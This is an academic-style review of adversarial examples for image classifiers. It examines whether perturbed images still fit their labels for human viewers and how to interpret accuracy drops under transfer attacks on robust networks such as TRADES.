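Accuracy under attack counts any answer other than the original label as a mistake, which is fair only if the perturbed image still shows what the label says. If a perturbation turns a blurry horse into a convincing dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is arguably right. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter found in 2018 that people often relabel images altered within the usual limits. Later experiments measured people's responses more closely and found that whether they still see the original class depends heavily on which network the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

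### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether perturbations that transfer well between networks also transfer to people (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). They built each perturbation using ten ImageNet networks at once, with an added layer that imitates the blurring of human peripheral vision, and changed each pixel value by at most 32/255 of its range. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

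As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation top to bottom before adding it to the same image. Flipping preserves the perturbation's size and texture but misaligns it with the image. On two networks outside the ensemble, the original perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the prediction on fewer than 1.5% of images.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial images than on the flipped controls. Most people, but not all, were less accurate on the adversarial images: 22 of 35 who sorted cats and dogs, 16 of 24 who sorted spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 who sorted the vegetables.

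A second test used images for which both answer choices were wrong, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. With a budget of 40/255, participants chose the attacker's class more than half the time in all three groups. Poor image quality alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the perturbations must have contained some information about that class.

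Elsayed and colleagues argue that the true class did not change, because a person with unlimited time still sees the original object. But Veerabadran and colleagues report a later rerun of the cat and dog test without a time limit, in which people misclassified 13.5% of adversarial images and 8.9% of controls. The effect may not depend on time pressure. However, the perturbation budget was so large that the perturbation may have covered up useful detail, and the researchers accept that this could explain part of the result.

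### Small biases with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255 on 256×256 photographs. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Three experiments, each with almost 400 people, used different pairs. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the bias towards the image that the networks favoured, averaged over the four budgets:

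| Pair of images | Question | Bias above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less so | Which looks more like a cat? | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with the perturbation mirrored | Which looks more like a cat? | 5 to 7 points |
| An object perturbed towards one wrong class, and the same object perturbed towards another | Which looks more like the first class? (or the second) | 5 to 7 points |

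Each design has a weakness. In the first, the perturbation could make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening it. In the second, the adversarial image was more visibly distorted than its control, although a further test suggested that people were not choosing on that basis. The third design is the most convincing, because people chose differently between the same two images when the question changed, but the question can sound absurd, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

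The bias grew with the perturbation budget but was already detectable at 2/255. In the third experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time at that budget, while a network that was not used to compute the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time. When participants classified single images, they made few errors even at 16/255.

### A biased choice and a changed perception

How can a perturbation influence choices without changing what people see? Suppose that each image gives an impression of how cat-like it is, and that this impression varies from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 1. If the average impression is higher by $d$ for one image than for the other, a viewer who always picks the stronger impression picks that image with probability

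$$\Pr(\text{predicted choice}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 52% corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.07, and the network's 85.3% to about 1.5. If an omelette falls five standard deviations short of looking like a cat, a shift of 0.07 will practically never make anyone call it one. The shift is still measurable, because each participant made 96 such choices and there were hundreds of participants.

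Forced-choice tests can also measure something other than perception. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 200 people handwritten digits that an attack had made a network misread. Participants had to guess the network's answer and could not choose the original digit, and 89% of them did better than chance. Earlier work on the same kind of image had found that people still read the digits correctly, so they could tell which wrong answer was the most plausible without believing it.

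Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that such agreement depends on which images and answer options the experimenter selects. When they controlled for these and other details of the design, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance. The 2023 study partly meets this objection by asking different questions about the same pair of images. However, a preference between two odd-looking omelettes does not show that people mistook what the picture shows.

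### Larger changes from robust networks

The strongest evidence of changed perception comes from robust source models. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations on a standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They showed the resulting 224×224 images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each. Participants then picked one of nine categories, such as dog, bird, crab or insect, which always included the original category.

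When perturbations of l2 length 30 came from the network trained at l2 length 3, people no longer named the original category in about 90% of reports. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations from the standard network did not lead people to choose the target category, and they disrupted recognition of the original only very weakly. Blending in part of a real picture of the target category, within the same l2 limit, did not work either. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the disruption, so the effect is unlikely to depend on people seeing the image only briefly.

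This effect is much larger than the biases in the paired-image experiments, and it fits the view that robust networks rely on patterns other observers also use. But the perturbations are larger too. An l2 length of 30, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, changes every pixel value by about 20 levels. Gaziv and colleagues call a length of 30 low because random perturbations of that length barely affect recognition and because two natural images are typically about 130 apart. It is high by the standards of attack research, where their demonstration page gives 3 or less as typical.

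Two further findings limit what the study implies for TRADES networks, which researchers usually train with an l-infinity budget. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a separately trained robust network. Networks trained with an l-infinity budget also produced significantly weaker targeted effects on people than those trained with an l2 budget.

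### CIFAR-10 images that lose their label

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on perturbations from a network trained with the TRADES loss, at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They took the 2,629 test images that their record-setting model misclassified under AutoAttack and had three people classify the attacked versions, then the clean ones. The raters chose among the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 was a fourth rater for the attacked images.

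The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. The paper's headline estimate is that people would score 90.46% on the attacked test set, assuming they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. This implies that they were about 64% accurate on the other 2,629 images, which they saw.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of those shown and 7.3% of the whole test set. The researchers described 39% of the invalid images as deceptive, meaning that most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. In one of these, a horse had become a plausible dog. The rest of the invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object.

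Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the l-infinity budget is a flawed definition of an attack, because it permits images that no longer fit their labels. They propose having people identify these images so they can be removed from the benchmark, which would raise their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. They also ran the weaker ten-step attack used in training on a test image of a horse, and the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training may therefore sometimes teach a network the wrong label.

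The basic finding seems right, but the 7.3% is a rough estimate:

- All three raters belonged to the research team.
- The network misclassifies 632 test images without any attack, so the sample contained many pictures that were probably hard to begin with.
- The raters saw each clean image after its attacked version, which may have helped them with the clean one.
- There was no flipped or random perturbation as a control, so the experiment cannot separate misleading detail from ordinary loss of quality. The deceptive images are the best evidence for the former.

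The proposed correction also favors the network. It removes invalid images only from those the network got wrong, so it can only raise the network's score.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes something similar on CIFAR-100. Attacks of 8/255 that fooled a classifier combining several image resolutions "not infrequently" changed what people saw in the same way. This observation comes from looking at examples, with no rate reported, so it adds only a little support.

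### Where robust networks and people part ways

An image change that fools a robust network does not necessarily change what people see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' answers. Each classifier matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

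When two classifiers disagree and a person has to side with one of them, the pair's average agreement with people is exactly 50%. The design therefore fixes the average over all four classifiers, and the near-chance figures show only that none of the four stood out as more human-like. A better measure is how often participants agreed with 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

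These pictures show that robust classifiers draw class boundaries in different places than people do. Some perturbations that cross a classifier's boundary will therefore leave people's answers unchanged, as happened with most of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. The pictures don't show how many images people would still label the same way after an attack of 8/255, because they were not small alterations of photographs.

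### What counts as subtle at each budget

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured whether people notice perturbations, but not whether the perturbations change an image's class. They told 330 people what perturbed images look like and asked them to pick out the altered ones among 224×224 photographs of birds. A majority spotted perturbations of 4/255, and over 80% spotted those of 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations, so they were probably not just answering "perturbed" most of the time. However, they were looking for alterations and saw several versions of each bird, so a casual viewer would presumably notice less.

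The table combines this with the evidence on class. The l2 lengths are the largest that each budget allows:

| Budget | 32×32 images | Images of about 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Length 0.9; no viewer study | Length 6.1; most informed viewers notice; slight bias in paired choices |
| 8/255 | Length 1.7; about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images lose their label when the source is very robust | Length 12.2; over 80% of informed viewers notice; slight bias in paired choices |
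| 16/255 | Length 3.5; no viewer study | Length 24.3; few classification errors in the 2023 paired-image study's follow-up; robust sources untested |

At 4/255, people will very probably still see the same broad class in a large photograph, because the perturbation is at most a fifth as long as those that disrupted 90% of reports. An attentive viewer may well notice that something is wrong with the picture, though. For CIFAR-10, 4/255 is likely to be safer than 8/255, but none of these studies measured this.

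At 8/255, image size matters most. A large photograph looks altered but usually still shows the same kind of object. In a CIFAR-10 image, an ear or a beak may be only a few pixels across, so there is less undisturbed detail to outweigh the perturbation. "Subtle" is still a fair description of most of these images, but not all when the perturbation comes from a strong TRADES network.

At 16/255, calling a perturbation "small" is hard to defend for CIFAR-10, because 8/255 already makes some labels invalid. For large photographs, it depends on which network the perturbation was made from. People still usually classified the images correctly when the perturbation came from an ensemble of accurate ImageNet networks. Perturbations from a robust network could mislead people more often, since their maximum l2 norm of 24.3 is not far below the 30 at which Gaziv and colleagues found massive disruption.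 That comparison is only suggestive, because the perturbations in their study could concentrate the change where it mattered most, which an l-infinity budget prevents.

All of these judgements concern broad classes such as "dog" or "bird". ImageNet has 120 classes for dogs alone, and a perturbation much too small to make a dog look like a cat could plausibly make one breed look like another. The existing viewer studies therefore cannot establish that an ImageNet label is still correct, even where people name the right animal. A direct test would ask dog experts to name the breed in perturbed photographs without a list of options. They would see the same photographs with 16/255 perturbations computed on a standard network and on a TRADES network, with mirrored perturbations as controls.

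## How to read an accuracy drop under a transfer attack

Even when every perturbed image still fits its label, the drop in a target model's accuracy depends on the source model as well as the target, and on the attack's settings, the choice of images and the target's starting accuracy. Several published claims about robust source models change once these factors are taken into account.

### Transfer accuracy is an upper estimate

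The TRADES network trained with a beta of 1 has 88.64% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, always with a budget of 0.031, for three choices of source:

| Network that supplies the gradients | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 87.60% | 1.04 |
| Mądry network | 70.14% | 18.50 |
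| The target itself | 49.14% | 39.50 |

The transfer attack in the first row causes few new errors, but the direct attack causes 38 times as many with perturbations of the same size. A small accuracy drop under a transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the attack may have come from an unsuitable source.

Adding more sources does not necessarily lower accuracy much. Suppose an image counts as an error if either the standard or the Mądry source fools the target on it. Even if the two sources caused new errors on different images, accuracy would only fall from 70.14% to about 69.1%, still 20 points above the white-box figure.

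Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, propose dividing the transfer attack's success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target to measure how much of the target's known weakness the transfer attack exposes. For the TRADES network with the Mądry source, the ratio of the accuracy drops is 18.50/39.50, or 0.47. The ratio of the raw error rates is higher, at 29.86/50.86, or 0.59, because the network's natural errors count as successes in both rates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoid this inflation by testing only on images that all the compared models classify correctly.

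The same ratio isn't available for the Mądry target. The TRADES paper lists a white-box accuracy of 47.04% for a Mądry network with 87.30% natural accuracy, but the transfer experiment used a different copy, whose natural accuracy was 85.49%.

### Comparing results on different targets

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples generated from TRADES networks are stronger in transfer attacks than those generated from standard or Mądry networks. Their comparison with Mądry networks rests on two accuracies for different targets. The Mądry network was 66.00% accurate on examples generated from the TRADES network, and the TRADES network was 70.14% accurate on examples generated from the Mądry network.

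The two targets' accuracies already differed by 3.15 points before any attack, which accounts for most of the 4.14-point gap under attack. Accuracy drops by 19.49 points for the Mądry target and 18.50 for the TRADES target. The remaining 0.99-point difference could mean that TRADES is the stronger source or that the Mądry network is the easier target.

The difference is also close to the sampling error. If no perturbation corrects an existing mistake, a drop $d$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

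$$\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error is about 0.40 points for the first drop and 0.39 for the second. Both experiments used the same images, so the drops are not independent. If they were, the 95% interval for their difference would run from −0.1 to 2.1 points. If the same images tend to fail in both experiments, the interval is narrower and might exclude zero. Checking this would require the result for each image, and even a clear difference would not show which source is stronger.

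The comparison with a standard source is much better, because both sources attacked the same Mądry target. The gap of 18.39 points is about 30 times its standard error, so the TRADES network is clearly the stronger source for this target and attack.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that TRADES networks resist transfer attacks better than Mądry networks. Against the standard source, the TRADES target keeps 87.60% accuracy and the Mądry target 84.39%. But the attack lowers accuracy by only 1.04 points for the TRADES target and 1.10 for the Mądry target, a difference of six images in 10,000. Nearly all of the TRADES target's advantage therefore comes from its higher natural accuracy. It is still the better classifier for someone facing this attack.

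All four MNIST drops are between 1.82 and 1.98 points, each with a standard error of about 0.14, so we cannot use them to rank the sources or the targets.

### Allowing for natural accuracy

Natural accuracy matters even more in the ImageNet experiment by Awad and colleagues. Their summary gives only the targets' accuracy under attack. Averaging the natural accuracies of the eight robust and eight standard targets allows the drops to be calculated too:

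| Source | Target | Natural accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Drop in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.32% | 13.16% | 51.16 | 80% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.28% | 26.58% | 51.70 | 66% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.32% | 48.09% | 16.23 | 25% |
| Standard | Standard | 78.28% | 32.88% | 45.40 | 58% |

Attacks from robust sources reduce the accuracy of robust and standard targets by almost exactly the same number of percentage points. Robust targets end up with about half the accuracy of standard ones because they were less accurate before the attack. Awad and colleagues point out this gap in final accuracy, but take it as a sign that robust networks share a vulnerability.

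Relative loss supports their reading better, since the robust targets lose 80% of their accuracy and the standard targets 66%. It seems the better measure here, because a network with 64% natural accuracy cannot lose more than 64 points. But it isn't decisive, because the two groups classify different images correctly before the attack, and some of those images may be easier to attack than others. A fairer test would use only images that all 16 targets classify correctly. Awad and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run this test.

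The contrast between standard and robust networks can be smaller for individual targets. Perturbations made on the robust EfficientNet-B0 reduce the accuracy of the standard MobileNetV3 from 73.05% to 5.85% and that of the robust version from 57.15% to 5.00%. The standard network loses about 15 percentage points more, but both lose between 91% and 92% of their original accuracy.

The main finding about sources does not depend on the measure. On the same robust targets, attacks from robust sources lower accuracy by 51 points, and attacks from standard sources lower it by 16.

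Awad and colleagues also compare attacks between robust networks, which leave 13.16% accuracy, with attacks between standard networks, which leave 32.88%. This comparison changes both the source and the target. Of the 19.7-point difference, 14.0 points come from the robust networks' lower natural accuracy and only 5.8 from a larger drop under attack.

### The budget of the attack

Awad and colleagues' transfer attack had eight times the budget of their robust networks' training. Their white-box results show how far this is beyond what the training can withstand. The averages below are for the eight robust targets:

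| Attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| White-box PGD, 2/255 | 36.4% |
| White-box PGD, 4/255 | 16.0% |
| White-box PGD, 5/255 | 10.1% |
| Transfer from standard sources, 16/255 | 48.1% |
| Transfer from robust sources, 16/255 | 13.2% |

Even the perturbations transferred from robust models reduce accuracy slightly less than direct perturbations under a third of their size. All 36 robust models in the collection share this weakness to direct attacks, with accuracy falling to between 2.8% and 12.8% under white-box PGD at 5/255.

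Wang, Zheng and colleagues raise a related objection to tests at 16/255. When any wrong label counts as a success, a large perturbation may work by damaging the picture rather than by exploiting a weakness that the source and target models share. They recommend 4/255 for untargeted attacks and use 16/255 only when the attacker must cause a particular wrong label.

Awad and colleagues used the same perturbation limit for both kinds of source, but perturbations from robust sources lowered robust targets' accuracy by 35 points more than those from non-robust sources. The size of the perturbation alone cannot explain that gap, so its pattern must matter. Some of those patterns may still have changed what a person would see.

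Any ranking of source models should state the perturbation budget. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) measured untargeted transfer to standard networks using an iterative attack with momentum. On ImageNet at 16/255, a robust source fooled the targets on 76.0% of images and a standard source on 44.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two robust sources fooled them on 29.1% and 24.9%, and a standard source on 83.9%. The dataset and networks changed along with the budget, so these results do not isolate the budget's effect. They reproduce the conflict between Awad and colleagues' ranking and Fenaux and colleagues' ranking within one study, using the same basic attack.

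### Attack settings that favour one source

Jiang and Chen's main subject is a setting called input diversity, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step of the attack. Most recent transfer attacks use it by default because it helps with standard sources. On ImageNet, it had the opposite effect with a robust source:

| | Without input diversity | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Robust source | 76.0% | 65.7% |
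| Standard source | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Robust source's lead | 32.0 points | 7.1 points |

A researcher could therefore use the same networks and images and report that the robust source was better by either 32 points or 7. With the better setting for each source, the robust source leads by 17.4 points. This is the fairest of the three comparisons because a competent attacker would tune the attack to the source. The tuning should use different targets from the final test, or it will exploit chance differences.

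Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing helps by averaging out noise in the source's gradients, but also does harm by shifting their direction. Robust networks have less noise to remove, so they get the harm without much of the benefit. They offer this as a possible explanation, and on CIFAR-100 the effect was within 1.5 points of zero. Whatever caused the loss measured on ImageNet, a tester who uses a robust source with the default setting can underestimate the attack and so overestimate the target's robustness.

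### Ratios of small drops

Fenaux and colleagues report that tests using only standard sources can underestimate the damage to robust targets by up to 3.73 times. This is the ratio of 17.19 to 4.61 points of added error on CIFAR-10. It is correct, but the same two results can sound very different:

- The added error is 3.73 times as large.
- The total error, including natural errors, is 1.74 times as large, at 29.47% instead of 16.89%.
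- Accuracy is 12.58 points lower, at 70.53% instead of 83.11%.
- Accuracy is 15% lower in relative terms.

The first figure is the most dramatic because its denominator is small. SSAH, a weak attack, is an extreme case in the same data. It added 0.14 points with standard sources and 2.30 with the least robust source, a 16-fold increase that amounts to about two extra errors per 100 images.

The "up to" matters because the factor of 3.73 comes from the strongest single result, which used the median robust source. The best attack from the most robust source added 15.56 points, or 3.4 times the standard figure, and the best from the least robust source added 11.72 points, or 2.5 times.

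The paper also expresses increases inconsistently. It describes a change from 1.66 to 8.07 points on ImageNet as an increase of 3.86 times, which is the difference divided by the starting value. Calculated in the same way as the 3.73, it would be 4.86, so the two published multiples are not comparable.

The robust targets are still stronger than the standard ones. Under the most damaging attack on each group, the robust CIFAR-10 targets keep 70.53% accuracy on average and the standard targets keep 1.57%. On ImageNet the figures are 63.51% and 28.91%. Fenaux and colleagues are right that tests with standard sources miss most of the transfer risk to robust models, but this doesn't mean earlier white-box tests overestimated those models' robustness. Only a few of the best CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench keep more than 70% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a direct attack would leave most of the robust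 targets with much lower accuracy than these transfer attacks do.

### Average source or worst source

A success rate averaged over source models describes an attacker who picks one source at random, and it can greatly understate the target's vulnerability. Suppose there are ten images and ten sources, and each source fools the target on a different image. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who tries every source fools the target on all ten images.

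Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured this gap directly in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 networks to distinguish real faces from manipulated ones, varying the architecture, pretraining and training data. They used each network to perturb 2,000 manipulated images, with a budget of 8/255, and tested whether the other networks classified them as real. Success rates include only images that the target network had classified as manipulated before the attack.

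They used a version of AutoAttack and CW-EOT, an attack that makes perturbations work under small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. The table gives the average success rate over the targets:

| Choice of source | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all other networks | 7.21% | 19.52% | |
| Worst source for each image, close matches excluded | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
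| Worst source for each image, any other network | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

The middle row excludes sources that share the target's architecture and those trained on all of the target's manipulated images. Even so, the success rate with either attack is more than three times the higher of the two averages.

The worst-source figures are not a forecast either, because an attacker who cannot observe the target does not know which source will work for which image. For most targets, the middle row covers 30 sources and two attacks, so finding a combination that works could take up to 60 submissions of the same picture. Mamede and colleagues therefore call these figures upper bounds. A service that limits repeated submissions would prevent most of this search.

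A realistic attacker probably falls in between, because some knowledge of the target helps. After the researchers matched the networks on their other properties, using a source network with the target's exact architecture raised AutoAttack's success rate by 22 points, and using one with the same pretraining raised CW-EOT's by 21 points. The TRADES transfer experiment used the same architecture and dataset for every network, so its accuracy drops may be closer to what a well-informed attacker would achieve than to an average over unrelated sources.

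The absolute rates may not apply to other classifiers, because many of these detectors were poor at the general task. On a mixture of manipulations, they ranked a manipulated image above a real one 75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. None of the detectors was defended, so the experiment does not show how large the gap would be for TRADES networks.

An attack's strength on the source was also a poor guide to how well it transferred. Both attacks fooled their own source on more than 99.7% of images, but CW-EOT transferred almost three times as well as AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a good test of a model under direct attack, but a low transfer rate with it is only weak evidence that a model resists transfer attacks.

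### What the uncertainty includes

A narrow margin of error may cover only one of several kinds of variation. Jiang and Chen show this for the cost of input diversity with their robust source:

| What varies | Result |
|---|---|
| The attack's random resizing, for the ConvNeXt target | Standard deviation of 0.9 points in the success rate |
| The images, for the ConvNeXt target | Loss of 19.0 points, 95% interval 16.4 to 21.6 |
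| The targets | Average loss of 12.1 points, 95% interval 7.2 to 16.9 |

The losses are measured only on images that the target classifies correctly without an attack, so their average is higher than the 10.3 points for all images. The interval is widest when it allows for variation among targets, because the effect ranged from 6 to 19 points across only four of them. A claim about targets in general needs this interval, and testing the same four networks on a million images would not make it much narrower.

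The same applies to Awad and colleagues' averages over 32 source-target pairs. Every pair used the same 2,000 images, and the pairs share four source and eight target architectures, so they are not independent experiments.

None of these intervals includes the effect of retraining the source. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* measured this effect with two VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. It compared 10,000 matching pairs of adversarial examples, made from 100 images, on 100 target networks. The two sources led to the same untargeted outcome, success or failure, 80% of the time. Without the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%.

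In a similar experiment in the same paper, 36% of untargeted attacks transferred. If attacks from two source models succeeded independently at that rate, their outcomes would agree about 54% of the time, so 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. But the excluded examples were all cases of agreement, so removing them was bound to lower the rate. The experiment shows that retraining the source model can change which attacks succeed. The average success rate may be more stable, because gains on some images can offset losses on others.

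The published transfer results for TRADES come from one network of each kind. The 18-point advantage over a standard source is probably too large to come from chance variation in training, but the one-point difference between the drops from TRADES and Mądry sources could easily come from it. Training several copies of each source would show how much of the difference remains.

### From a benchmark to a deployed system

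A benchmark measures the drop in accuracy when every image is attacked. If only one image in 1,000 were adversarial, a 51-point drop would lower a service's overall accuracy by about 0.05 points. That could still be serious, because an attacker chooses the images for which a mistake is useful.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* argues that average transfer rates exaggerate the threat, because many attackers cannot risk failure. For example, a person trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system may find an 80% chance of success unacceptable, because it leaves a 20% chance of being caught. The paper concludes that the threat can probably be disregarded when failure has serious consequences for the attacker.

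The argument is sound for an attacker who has one attempt and faces serious consequences for failing, but much weaker for someone uploading banned pictures from disposable accounts. If each upload had an independent 30% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would get through 97% of the time.

The evidence that transfer is unpredictable also comes from an attack whose perturbations end very close to the source's decision boundary, so a small difference between the networks can decide whether they fool the target. Larger perturbations can transfer more reliably. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, visible perturbations made using the standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced the standard MobileNetV3's accuracy to 5.35%. An attacker who could accept changes that visible would rarely fail against that target.

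A company estimating its risk from transfer attacks cannot test every possible source model. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) recommend choosing at least one source that resembles the company's model and at least one that doesn't, and preferably five or more in total. They measure resemblance with centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks' internal responses vary over the same inputs. For convolutional networks, they suggest counting a score above about 0.55 as similar and one below about 0.35 as dissimilar.

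This is a sensible way to avoid testing with five near-copies of the same source, but it is an untested proposal. The results for robust networks suggest that the sources should vary in robustness as well as in resemblance, because attacks from a standard source can miss nearly all of a robust target's vulnerability to transfer attacks.

Even a well-chosen benchmark leaves out parts of a real system. A service may compress or crop uploaded images, combine the classifier with other checks, or use labels that don't match any public dataset. Accuracy drops measured on a benchmark are therefore more useful for comparing designs under the same conditions than for predicting how often a deployed system will fail.

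### Whether robust models create an ecosystem risk

Awad and colleagues argue that adversarial training creates an "ecosystem" risk: each robust model protects its owner but gives attackers a better source for attacking everyone else. One way to weigh this is to compare the accuracy of standard and robust targets when attackers can use either kind of source. The figures for Fenaux and colleagues are averages over nine attacks, with the median robust source:

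| Target and source | Fenaux, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Fenaux, ImageNet, 4/255 | Awad, ImageNet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard target, standard source | 22.59% | 42.57% | 32.88% |
| Standard target, robust source | 73.17% | 67.62% | 26.58% |
| Robust target, standard source | 85.18% | 69.96% | 48.09% |
| Robust target, robust source | 78.72% | 67.44% | 13.16% |

In Fenaux and colleagues' experiments, robust training is clearly worthwhile. When attackers use whichever source model produces the stronger attack on each target, a robust CIFAR-10 target keeps 78.72% accuracy and a standard one keeps 22.59%. On ImageNet, the figures are 67.44% and 42.57%. Robust sources make attacks on other robust models stronger, but this drawback is much smaller than the protection robust training provides.

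Awad and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. When each target is attacked from whichever source model lowers its accuracy more, the robust targets keep 13.16% accuracy and the standard ones 26.58%. On these figures, classifiers would be more exposed to transfer attacks if everyone used such robust models than if nobody did.

The risk is therefore real for lightly trained robust models facing large perturbations. Attackers can exceed the perturbation budget used in training, so this case is fair to consider. But it is a poor basis for a general warning about adversarial training, and most of the extra harm falls on other robust models.

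The word "ecosystem" also suggests a wider effect that these experiments did not measure. They compared pairs of networks and did not estimate how much releasing another robust model would help attackers. It would probably help them little, because public collections already offer dozens of robust models and attackers can train their own. Attackers can also make a source model smoother without adversarial examples, which worked better than adversarial training in some tests.

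Wang, Zheng and colleagues claim more broadly that breaking one defence can leave its whole family vulnerable. Their strongest result concerns purifiers, programs that try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Perturbations of up to 4/255, computed through one purifier, succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against others based on filtering, compression or image generation.

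The small budget makes this result more worrying than a similar rate at 16/255 would be. But the source and target systems used the same classifier behind their purifiers. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the purifier's effect, and they note that transfer from some purifiers was still weak. A private system would usually have a different classifier as well, which would probably lower the success rate. The result is good evidence that changing the purifier alone offers little protection, but weaker evidence about entirely separate systems.

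Awad and colleagues want robustness tests to also measure how well a model's perturbations transfer to other models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues want designers to aim for defences that fail in different ways. Both proposals are reasonable, and neither requires giving up adversarial training.

### What a report should state

Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute biased assessments of transfer attacks partly to the lack of a standard framework for testing them. A reader can interpret an accuracy drop properly if the report gives:

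- the architecture, training data, training method and training budget of every source and target, with the number of independently trained copies;
- each target's natural accuracy and white-box accuracy on the same images, the latter at the same budget as the transfer attack;
- the attack's norm, budget, loss, number of steps and input transformations, and whether the researchers tuned them separately for each source;
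- the number of images, how the researchers chose them, and which ones the success rate includes;
- results for every pair of source and target, including a standard source for comparison, as well as the average and the worst source for each image;
- the effect of random noise of the same size;
- an uncertainty interval, with a statement of whether it covers images, targets, retrained sources or only the attack's random choices.
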